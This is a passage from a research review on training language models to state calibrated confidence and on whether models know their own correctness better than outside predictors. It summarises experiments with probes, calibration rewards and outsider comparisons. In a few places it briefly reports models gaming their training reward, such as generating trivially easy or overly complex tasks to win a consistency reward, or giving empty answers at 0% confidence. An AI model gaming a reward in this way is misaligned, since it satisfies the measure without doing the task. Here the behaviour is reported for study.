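Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with the same combined reward to compare it with their own method. They too found that the combined reward greatly reduced calibration error, but their gains in discrimination were much smaller. After training on Big-Math, a collection of mathematics problems, their model had an AUROC of 0.59 on new problems from that collection, compared with the 0.73 that Damani and colleagues had reported. After training on HotpotQA, its AUROC was 0.57 both on similar questions and on other tests.

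Lee and Lee trained on twice as many mathematics problems as the other group but sampled 8 responses to each instead of 32, and nobody has tested which difference matters. The improvement also depends on the model. With Qwen3-8B, their AUROC was 0.76 on mathematics, compared with 0.66 for the correctness-only reward, and 0.66 on other subjects, compared with 0.55. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved more on mathematics, from 0.51 to 0.80.

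In their own method, the model also states how confident it is in its reasoning, and is penalised for being confident in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. To check where the better calibration came from, they randomly shuffled the confidence scores of a Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way among its answers, so that the scores no longer had any connection to the answers they were attached to.

| Confidence scores | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
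|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only reward | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Lee's method, shuffled | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Lee and Lee's method | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Lee and Lee correctly conclude that the improvement doesn't come solely from a wider spread of scores, since shuffling made calibration worse. But more than nine tenths of the improvement remained after shuffling. At least in this model, training mostly taught a suitable overall distribution of confidence and very little about which answers deserved more confidence.

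Stating confidence as text may be part of the difficulty. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that trained models tend to give the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers, even when the reward includes a calibration term. Damani and colleagues, however, found that their model used the full range of values. Because the model samples its confidence as text, training can only make that text more or less likely and can't directly raise or lower the number. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* therefore proposes reading confidence from the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs, which training can adjust directly.

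### Training only the confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues obtained the strongest discrimination among these studies. They used TriviaQA without its accompanying text, so the model had to rely on memory and could not use a missing paragraph as a clue. Llama-3-8B stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and they trained only that confidence, using a reward based on log loss.

| Test | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC of a trained probe |
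|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Accuracy stayed the same, so the model had become much better at judging the answers it already gave. Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reached AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, although three of them still had calibration errors of about 0.09 to 0.15. These results also show that, on familiar kinds of question, training can teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones well without changing the answers.

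Bani-Harouni and colleagues believe the training lets a model use internal information about whether its answers are true, and that the results on new tests suggest a "general confidence awareness". But discrimination was much weaker on those tests, perhaps partly because both are multiple choice, where a model can guess correctly by luck and can't tell that it has. Some of what the model learned may also have been specific to trivia, such as which subjects or kinds of question it usually gets right.

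Agreement among sampled answers was also a good signal, and it required no training. With several answers per TriviaQA question from the original model, it gave an AUROC of 0.82. The trained model did slightly better with a single answer. It may have learned to estimate how consistent its answers would be, perhaps combining that estimate with other cues.

### Rewarding agreement

Some training methods reward a model for consistency. In *KnowRL* (2025), Kale and Dhami had a model invent tasks that it judged feasible or infeasible for itself, then judge each task eight more times. The reward was the share of those eight judgements that agreed with the majority. It did not depend on whether the model could do the task, so a model that always judged an impossible task feasible would receive the full reward.

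The headline improvement of 28% is relative. On a test of whether the model's judgements agreed with its earlier ones, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 34% to 43%. On SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions with independent labels, its score rose from 56 to 63 out of 100. The gain on SelfAware shows that consistency training can help a model recognise unanswerable questions, which is different from knowing whether it remembers a particular fact. The models also learned to exploit the reward by producing tasks that were too easy or too complex, with wording that made agreement likely. Kale and Dhami had to filter these out.

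In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also aim mainly at consistency, though their reward includes smaller terms for correctness and calibration. They want a model's stated confidence to be faithful, meaning that it matches how often the model gives the same information when sampled repeatedly. A model that always gives the same wrong answer is faithful if it says it is certain.

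Their method adds a further judgement. After stating its confidence in each sentence of an answer, the model predicts how many of those figures are faithful. If $\hat F$ is the predicted share and $F$ the measured one, the accuracy of the prediction is:

$$Z = 1 - (\hat F - F)^2$$

When a response is more faithful than average, the training procedure multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by $1+Z$, so an accurate prediction can double that advantage. Liu and colleagues report that the procedure improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and that training on one dataset carried over to various other tasks without reducing accuracy or calibration.

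This comes closer than the other methods to rewarding a model for assessing its own judgements. But a model could earn much of the extra reward just by learning its average faithfulness. If the true share were 0.6 on half of its responses and 1 on the other half, always predicting 0.8 would give a $Z$ of 0.96 every time.

### Two ways of asking the same thing

If training had taught a model to detect how sure it is, we would expect its confidence judgments to improve however we ask for them. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this by asking for confidence in two ways. In one task, the model answered a question and gave a number for its confidence. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it thought it was more likely to answer correctly.

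They used supervised fine-tuning. For each training question, they sampled several answers and calculated how many agreed with the most common one. They then looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement and used this as the target confidence. For the comparison task, the target was the question with the higher agreement. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on trivia, arithmetic and academic questions, and tested them on three new subjects. The table gives the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence:

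| Test | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training the model to state its confidence also improved its stated confidence on new subjects, though the gain on law was not statistically significant. Training it to compare questions did not improve its stated confidence, and training it to state confidence did not reliably improve its comparisons, although it did get better at picking the medical question it would answer correctly. Training on both tasks gave the best stated confidence on new subjects, both for this model and for Llama 3.1 70B. For Llama, however, it did not improve comparisons over training on comparisons alone.

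Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines instead of two ways of expressing one sense of uncertainty. This counts against the idea that training taught the models a general ability to recognize what they know. But the models might still have a single internal signal and have to learn separately how to turn it into a number and into a choice. If so, training on one task wouldn't help with the other.

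### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

These studies differ in both the training method and the signal it uses.

| Study | How the model learned to state confidence | What the training signal depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Whether the answer was right |
| Lee and Lee | Reinforcement learning | Whether the answer was right |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, confidence only | Whether the answer was right |
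| Liu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Mainly agreement among sampled answers, with correctness as a smaller part |
| Kale and Dhami | Reinforcement learning of yes-or-no judgements about tasks | Agreement among the judgements |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Agreement among sampled answers, converted to average accuracy |

In supervised training, researchers must choose the target confidence in advance, which limits what the model can learn. In Steyvers and colleagues' training set, two questions with the same level of agreement among the model's answers got the same target, apart from random noise, even if the model was right on one and wrong on the other. A model that learned these targets perfectly would report its consistency as a percentage. A reward for correctness also encourages the model to use any other information that predicts whether an answer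 is right.

Supervised training can avoid this limit by giving each right answer a target of 1 and each wrong answer a target of 0, as Damani and colleagues did for their classifiers. With a proper scoring rule, the ideal prediction is then the same as the ideal confidence under a calibration reward. But classifiers trained this way did well on familiar subjects and poorly on new ones. On mathematics, Damani and colleagues' classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, against 0.67 for the model trained with the combined reward. On other subjects, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.55, against 0.60 for the model. Lee and Lee found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B, and the probe in Bani-Harouni and colleagues' study also lost most of its accuracy on new subjects.

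These experiments don't establish that reinforcement learning caused the better transfer, although Tan and colleagues cite earlier research in which it generalised better than supervised training and caused less forgetting. A classifier or probe is a separate predictor that doesn't write out its reasoning, so the training method wasn't the only difference, and none of the experiments trained the same model's stated confidence by both methods with the same correctness signal. A fair comparison would also need to account for timing, because reinforcement learning scores the model's current answers, whereas supervised targets describe the model as it was when the researchers collected them.

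The two methods can also be combined. Before one of their mathematics runs, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples that discussed possible errors but gave no confidence figures. This raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 on mathematics and from 0.60 to 0.66 on other subjects. But it cut accuracy on the other subjects from 51% to 44%, largely because the model often found the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in its place. Instructing the model not to do this brought accuracy back to 50% but removed most of the gain in AUROC on those subjects.

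All these experiments used models much weaker than today's leading ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect their method to work on larger models but tested none above 9 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues tested leading models, which lost points by answering too often when errors carried a heavy penalty. Such tests of finished models can reveal overconfidence, but not whether the developers used a calibration reward or how much difference it made.

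### What a better score can come from

One result rules out the simplest explanation, that a model has memorised its success rate on each topic. Damani and colleagues had their trained model answer the same questions 16 times, and also had it reassess one fixed attempt 16 times. Its confidence varied noticeably more between attempts than between reassessments of the same attempt. The topic was the same on every attempt, so the model must have been responding to something about the attempt itself.

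The model may have based its confidence on the text it had just written. When asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, it wrote that it would need to look the answer up, then gave a name. It also noted that the name was not well known in oceanography, and stated 25% confidence. The answer was wrong, so the low confidence improved its score. But anyone reading the response could have reached the same judgement for the same reasons.

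The model also assigned too much total confidence to contradictory answers. When only one answer to a question can be right, the model's confidence in its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on other tests. This can happen when a model rates how plausible each answer looks without fully accounting for the alternatives.

As long as convincing answers are usually correct, a model that bases its confidence only on how convincing its answer looks can score as well as one that bases it on how securely it remembers the fact.

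## Whether a model knows its own correctness better than an outsider

Any model can judge how convincing an answer looks, even if it didn't write the answer. To test whether a model also has privileged access to its own state, researchers compare its judgements of its own answers with an outsider's. If it has such access, its judgements should be more accurate. In similar comparisons with people, psychologists usually found that people had a modest advantage in judging themselves.

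To test this in language models, researchers record which questions a target model answers correctly. They then train two predictors on this record, one built on the target and the other, the outsider, built on a different model. Both predictors estimate whether the target will answer new questions correctly, and the researchers compare their AUROCs. If the outsider weren't trained on the record, it might score lower only because it hadn't learned which subjects the target is good at.

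### Two models predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* reports this comparison for Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models of about the same size. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples to predict, with "yes" or "no", whether a named model had answered a question correctly. They used the probability of "yes" as the fine-tuned model's confidence and tested the model on about 3,500 other questions.

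When the predictors could read the target's answers, Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.79. Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen could often tell that Llama was wrong because it knew the right answer. Qwen's lead over Llama was smaller when the two judged Qwen's answers. A model with a false belief will tend to give the wrong answer and then judge it correct, while an outsider may not share the belief.

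Judging a visible answer is therefore largely a test of how well the judge knows the subject. To remove that advantage, the researchers hid the answers and had the predictors go by the question alone. Llama then predicted its own results correctly on 77.6% of questions, and Qwen predicted Llama's on 78.2%. These percentages reveal little, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so a predictor could match them by always saying yes. The AUROCs are more informative:

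| Whose correctness | Predictor built on Qwen | Predictor built on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's | 0.753 | 0.747 |

Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, but its lead in AUROC was 0.031 when predicting itself and only 0.006 when predicting Llama. If Qwen were simply better at this kind of prediction, we would expect similar leads, so the extra 0.025 might come from private information. Two pairs of smaller models had the same pattern, with extra leads of 0.018 and 0.010. But with 3,500 test questions, chance could easily move each AUROC by 0.02, so none of these results is convincing on its own.

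The researchers also compared five models without any training and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.79 when predicting its own correctness and between 0.82 and 0.84 when predicting that of the other four. The researchers conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. This is sound as practical advice, since choosing a stronger predictor helps far more than having the model predict its own correctness.

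### One predictor for many models

The same researchers then trained a single predictor, called a generalized correctness model, on the records of eight target models. It was a copy of Qwen3-8B, and its input was the target's name, the question and the target's full response. The researchers compared it with eight other copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained on the record of one target.

The generalized model was more accurate for every target, by 2.2 percentage points on average. When the target was Qwen3-8B itself, the generalized model had an AUROC of 0.867, against 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record. It also did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, than a copy trained on that record (0.876 against 0.853).

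To find out what the generalized model relied on, the researchers hid parts of its input. With only the target's name, the question and the letter of the chosen answer, it had an AUROC of 0.852. Hiding the name lowered this to 0.847, so the model relied little on which model's answer it was given. Even with no answer in the input, training on eight records gave about 2 points more accuracy than training on one, because the same questions tend to be difficult for different models.

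These results show how well a predictor can do without self-knowledge, but they don't show that models have none. The generalized model learned from eight times as many examples as each of its rivals, and when it saw an answer, it could check the answer against its own knowledge of the subject. Either advantage could outweigh the benefit of a small amount of private information.

### What the question alone can predict

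A probe that reads a model's internal state directly can still have this problem, because the model's activations also encode the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of the success of such probes comes from question-side shortcuts, which are features of the question that predict whether the model will be right.

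A probe can use a question's topic to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It can also use the question's form, since a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Flaws in a dataset can help a probe too. If the answer key accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics, it will mark some correct answers wrong, and a probe can learn to predict failure on questions of that kind.

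Nobody can list every shortcut, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. They use sBERT, a small model with 23 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It contains very little knowledge about the world and has no access to Llama-3-8B, the model being tested. They train a classifier on sBERT's numbers for each question to predict whether Llama will answer correctly, and treat the classifier's AUROC as the part of the predictive performance that the question explains. They subtract this from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations and attribute the difference to self-awareness.

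The table gives their results for ParaRel, which tests recall of simple facts, and Explain, which asks for longer answers. In the rows for new subjects, the test questions came from subjects absent from the training questions.

| Questions | AUROC from the question alone | AUROC of the probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
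| Explain, familiar subjects | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

On ParaRel, a classifier that sees only the question achieves about five sixths of the probe's margin above chance, so the probe's score of 0.89 is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. On new subjects, where memorising a success rate for each subject doesn't help, the probe is much less accurate but further ahead of the question-only classifier. For Explain, the probe's lead is smaller on new subjects, so its private information, if that is what the lead measures, doesn't always carry over to them.

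The subtraction is only a rough guide. A larger outsider might detect cues that sBERT misses, such as how obscure a person is, and the method would wrongly count these as self-awareness. It can also underestimate self-awareness, because when the topic and the strength of a memory predict the same result, it attributes the prediction entirely to the question.

Seo and colleagues tested a simple signal that held up well on new subjects. They told Llama to answer in one word and used the probabilities it gave to its most likely first tokens. On ParaRel, this signal had an AUROC of only 0.69 on familiar subjects, far below the probe's, but 0.73 on new ones, slightly above the probe's. A summary of a few probabilities can carry little information about the topic, so more of its predictive power probably comes from the model's own state.

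Probes can also use shortcuts in the answers, such as their length. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove these by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training probes to detect whether that word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so answer length alone could not predict the label. Probes trained on trivia reached AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74 on two other sets of questions. But a probe can still combine the added word with the topic, because "True" is probably correct for an answer about a subject the model is good at. The method therefore removes fewer shortcuts than it seems to, and the experiment included no outsider for comparison.

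### Testing on the questions where models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* accepts that outsiders usually predict a model's correctness as well as the model does, but explains this differently. It found that models of similar size were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outsider's private signs of whether it is right itself therefore usually predict the target's correctness too, which hides any advantage the target has in predicting its own correctness.

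The researchers therefore tested the predictors on disagreement subsets, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. For each pair of models, the procedure was:

1. Both models answer every question, and the researchers record which answers are right.
2. The researchers store each model's activations at the last token of the question, before it starts to answer.
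3. They train a self-probe on the target's activations and an external probe on the outsider's. Both learn to predict the target's correctness, using all kinds of question.
4. On held-out questions, they keep only those where the two models had opposite results, and compare the AUROCs of the two probes.

Training on the disagreement subset as well would have invalidated the test. In that subset, the outsider is wrong whenever the target is right, so an external probe could learn to detect when the outsider is right and predict the opposite for the target.

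On the full question sets, only Gemma's correctness was clearly easier to predict from its own activations than from another model's. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best external predictor of the other two models' correctness, so they may just represent questions more usefully. On the disagreement subsets, self-probes beat external probes for all three models on all three sets of factual questions, but had no advantage in mathematics.

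The researchers put the factual advantage at about 5%, meaning the self-probe covered about 5% of the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect score. The difference in AUROC is smaller. The table shows the self-probe's AUROC minus that of the best external probe, averaged over each model's layers, in a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Target | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreement subset | MATH, disagreement subset |
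|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

The factual advantage was larger, between 0.03 and 0.08, at the best layer of each of the three smaller models. But the self-probes still did poorly on these questions. The reported figures imply that Gemma's self-probe had an AUROC of about 0.75 on all TriviaQA questions but only about 0.53 on the disagreement subset, where the best external probe was at chance.

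### What a disagreement subset can show

Testing only on questions where the two models disagree also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. Suppose the target and the outsider answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 500, both are wrong on 300, and each is the only one right on another 100. Suppose also that an external probe perfectly predicts whether the outsider will be right, and that the same predictions are used for the target. They will be correct on 800 questions, with an AUROC of 0.79. On the 200 questions where the models disagree, every prediction will be wrong, and the AUROC will be 0.

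Real external probes are less extreme, but anything they have learned about the outsider's own success will hurt them in the same way. This effect could therefore account for part of the self-probe's lead. The researchers considered a different objection, that questions on which models disagree are harder to predict, and replied that this should hurt both probes equally. Their reply doesn't address the reversal, which hurts only the external probe.

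The consistent gap between the probes is still evidence that the activations of at least some of these models carry model-specific information about which facts they will get right. If activations contained only public information about the question, there would be no reason for a consistent gap. But the gap doesn't measure how much a model gains from its own information, and the AUROCs on full sets of questions suggest that the gain is usually close to nothing.

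Nor does model-specific information have to be knowledge of the truth, since it could be output consistency.

### Facts and mathematics

On factual questions, the self-probe's advantage appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model and grew in later layers. *Masked by Consensus* interprets this as a sign of memory retrieval, which other researchers have located in the middle layers. On MATH, the difference between the self-probe and external probes stayed near zero in all layers. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, external probes mostly did better, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, so the estimates are imprecise.

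Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found a similar divide with a different kind of outsider. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, recording each model's activations after it read a question and before it answered. To build a deliberately simple probe, they averaged the activations separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. The further a new question's activations lie along this direction, the more likely the model is to answer correctly.

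For comparison, they trained a text-based predictor on numerical representations of the questions from an OpenAI model. Both predictors learned from TriviaQA and then faced other kinds of question without further training. Averaging their results over the six models gives these AUROCs:

| Test questions | Text-based predictor | Probe on the model |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 |
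| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The text-based predictor did slightly better on the kind of question it had trained on, but the probe generalized much better to new facts. We would expect this if the text-based predictor had learned which trivia topics the model tends to get right, while the probe had found something less tied to topic. However, a text-based predictor is a weaker comparison than another language model, which might have generalized as well as the probe if it had been trained on text about the same people and cities.

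The probe may well be measuring how familiar the person in the question is. Among the birth-year questions that Mistral 7B answered correctly, those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Among those it got wrong, the question about the writer A. A. Milne had one of the highest scores, though the model's answer was ten years off.

An experiment in *Masked by Consensus* supports this interpretation. The researchers reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting activations. On the three sets of factual questions, these probes kept between 54% and 75% of the original probes' margin above chance. How familiar a name is to a model depends on the model's training text, so familiarity can be private information and still be a cue. Models trained on much of the same text will find many of the same names familiar, which may be why outsiders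 do so well.

Mathematics may differ because of when the probes make their predictions. Park and colleagues point out that a person can often tell at once whether they know a fact, but may discover whether they can solve a problem only by working on it. Both sets of probes read the activations before the model had done any work. Even then, the activations helped to predict success in mathematics when the probes had trained on mathematics problems, but an outsider's activations were about as useful as the model's own. The direction learned from trivia didn't carry over to GSM8K. It did work on sums such as 5 plus 2, which fits the explanation about timing, because a model can recall those answers much as it recalls a fact. None of these results shows that a model can't judge a solution it has finished.

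### Changing what the model knows

Researchers can also keep the question and the predictor the same and change what the model knows. Hampton did something similar with monkeys when he left out the picture they would have had to remember. If the model's confidence changes with its knowledge, that confidence can't come from the question alone, as in the example of the model that learns the capital of France.

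Park and colleagues based such a test on FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events, which a model can't have learned about from ordinary text. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on half of the questions and answers, which raised its accuracy from 1.5% to 51.6%. They then trained it to say whether it knew the answers to real trivia questions. Finally, they asked it whether it knew the answers about the invented events, which it had not been trained to do.

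The trivia training used an evolution strategy, a method that tries out random changes to a model and keeps moving towards the ones that work. In each round, the researchers made many copies of the model and added different random noise to the parameters of each. Every copy answered trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, said yes or no to whether it knew each answer. It scored one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no matched the result. The next version of the model was:

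$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{N}\left(s_1 e_1 + s_2 e_2 + \dots + s_N e_N\right)$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the model's parameters before and after the round, $N$ is the number of copies, $e_1$ is the noise added to the first copy, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The term $s_1$ is the first copy's score relative to the others, so the parameters move towards the noise of higher-scoring copies and away from the noise of lower-scoring ones.

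If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is $2p$ points when it says yes and 1 point when it says no, so it does best to say yes whenever $p$ is above one half. The point for a right answer is necessary because when the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question, much as the model trained on the Brier score alone learned to give empty answers with 0% confidence.

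They measured the result with $d'$, a score from signal detection theory that discounts a general tendency to say yes:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often the model said yes to questions it got right, and the false alarm rate is how often it said yes to questions it got wrong. The function $z$ converts each rate to a position on a normal curve. A model scores 0 if it says yes equally often in both cases, and Park and colleagues treat a score of 1 as moderate.

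On real trivia, $d'$ rose from 0.20 to 0.93. It also rose on three other sets of factual questions, which is evidence that the model had not just learned which TriviaQA topics it was good at. The researchers argue that an evolution strategy suits this task because it scores a model's behaviour across separate conversations. But GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, also raised $d'$, to 0.70. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 0.87 and the evolution strategy reached 1.02.

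On the invented events, $d'$ was 0.20 once the model had learned the facts and 0.65 after the trivia training. Park and colleagues conclude that the training had linked the model's reports to its new knowledge, independently of how familiar the questions were.

The other figures make this improvement hard to accept. The share of yes-or-no answers that matched the model's results fell from 53.9% to 49.0% during the trivia training. Always saying no would have matched 48.9% of the time, because the model got 51.1% of the questions right. If the published figures are correct, a $d'$ of 0.65 is possible at that match rate only if the model said yes to at most about one question in a thousand. The improvement would then depend on a handful of answers. The model might still have a good internal signal but far too high a threshold for saying yes, and detecting that would require the probabilities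 behind its answers. The paper's analysis of those probabilities for real trivia found an AUROC of about 0.75 after training.

Familiarity could also explain the result. The model had studied half of the questions and got about half of the full set right, so the questions it could answer were probably mostly the ones it had studied. It could have said yes because it had seen the wording before, without detecting whether it could recall the answer. The events were invented, so the familiarity couldn't have come from the model's original training, but it could have come from the fine-tuning that taught it the facts.

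In experiments with people, Reder and Ritter avoided this problem by making pairs of numbers familiar without giving practice at the original answer. A comparable test could show the model every question about the invented events equally often but supply the true answers to only half of them. If the model were more confident about that half, familiarity with the questions could not be the reason.

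The researchers couldn't run even the original test with reinforcement learning. After the model had learned the invented facts, they applied GRPO and another common method, PPO, but the model's accuracy on those facts dropped to nearly zero before its reports about what it knew measurably improved.

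## What trained confidence follows when the model is confidently wrong

A model is usually right when a question is familiar and its answers are consistent. We can therefore test whether its confidence follows these cues or the truth only on questions where it consistently gives the same wrong answer. Koriat's self-consistency model implies that people will be confidently wrong on such questions, and several recent experiments have examined whether trained language models are too.

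### A question the model always gets wrong

Yax and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, because the probabilities a model gives to the options show exactly how accurate and how consistent it is. They define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. They define output consistency as:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability.

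Suppose a medical question has four options and the model gives 97% to option B and 1% to each of the others. The entropy is 0.168 and $\ln 4$ is 1.386, so consistency is 0.88. The calculation doesn't use the right answer, so consistency is 0.88 whether or not B is correct.

| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Right option | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | B | 0.97 | 0.88 |
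| 1%, 97%, 1%, 1% | C | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 20%, 60%, 10%, 10% | B | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 25% each | Any | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that judged itself only by its consistency would state the same confidence in the first two rows. If answers this consistent are right nine times in ten, its best estimate is 0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.87. That estimate is perfectly calibrated over many such questions, but it is 0.86 too high whenever the model is wrong.

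We would also expect such a model never to predict an accuracy much below 25%. When its answers are least consistent, it is guessing, and a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. To predict 1%, it would need evidence that it was about to choose a wrong option.

### Ten models that learned to predict their accuracy

Yax and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on a question before answering it. They added small sets of extra parameters, called adapters, to each model and a probe to its last layer, then trained both to bring the probe's output close to the original model's accuracy. The questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They tested each model on categories absent from its training, such as ophthalmology and physiology in the medical set.

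Before training, each model stated its chance of being right as a percentage, and the correlation between these percentages and the model's accuracy was 0.04. After training, the correlation between a probe's output and accuracy was 0.73, with improvement for every model on every set of questions. Some of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of the models' stated percentages.

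The researchers then compared the trained confidence with both accuracy and consistency. These are the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, new topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, new category | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence was about right when the model gave the correct option a high probability. Its confidence was far too high on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and never fell below 25%. We would expect this from a model that judges itself by its consistency. Its confidence still correlated strongly with accuracy because most of its consistent answers were right.

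Arithmetic gave the opposite result. The model had already trained on easy addition, easy subtraction and harder multiplication, and the new category was easy multiplication, in which one number has a single digit. The model's confidence followed its accuracy almost perfectly, so its confidence must have been low even on problems where it reliably chose a wrong option.

Most of the other models showed the same contrast. On the academic and medical questions, the correlation with consistency was higher than the correlation with accuracy by an average of 0.12. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was higher by 0.27.

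### Nearby questions and distant ones

Arithmetic might be a subject in which models can detect their own errors. Yax and colleagues tested this by running each trained model on all five sets of questions, which included four-option and ten-option versions of both the academic and arithmetic questions.

| Training questions | Test questions | Correlation with accuracy minus correlation with consistency |
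|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | All sets, including arithmetic | −0.13 |

Models that had trained on other subjects judged their arithmetic by consistency too. Confidence followed accuracy only when the training had included similar questions.

The same was true of individual questions. The researchers used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. Confidence tended to be closer to accuracy on questions similar to the training ones and closer to consistency on dissimilar ones. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

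The models first learned to match their confidence to their consistency. On every set of questions, the correlation between the two peaked early in training and then stayed about the same. With more training on academic and medical questions, confidence matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but not on new topics. The models had in effect memorised how well they did on particular questions. On arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy much sooner, and it also did so on the new category.

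A probe on the last layer might pick up consistency only because the model is about to convert those activations into answer probabilities. To test this, the researchers retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network. Overall, the probe's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55. On academic and medical questions, confidence still followed consistency, relative to accuracy, as closely as before. On arithmetic, it no longer followed accuracy much better than consistency. This suggests that information about consistency is available well before the final layer. Tracking accuracy seems to need the later layers, though it may just need more computation, since a probe at the midpoint can use only half the network.

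Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state, and accuracy tracking as third-person metacognition, because the model learns its success rate on familiar kinds of question, as an outside observer could. The model that had learned its success rates on capitals and bishops would be using third-person metacognition.

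The third-person description fits the evidence well, because the adapted network could no longer answer questions after training. It was a modified copy predicting the original model's results. The first-person description has weaker support. The experiment had no outside predictor for comparison, and models trained on similar text may be consistent on many of the same questions. The researchers also did not change a model's consistency to see whether its confidence changed with it.

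If this is right, the part of the training that carried over to new subjects reflected the model's own state, specifically how settled it was on an answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The usual worry about shortcuts would then need revising, because we might expect a model to detect its own knowledge on any subject and to use shortcuts only on familiar ones.

### Errors built from real associations

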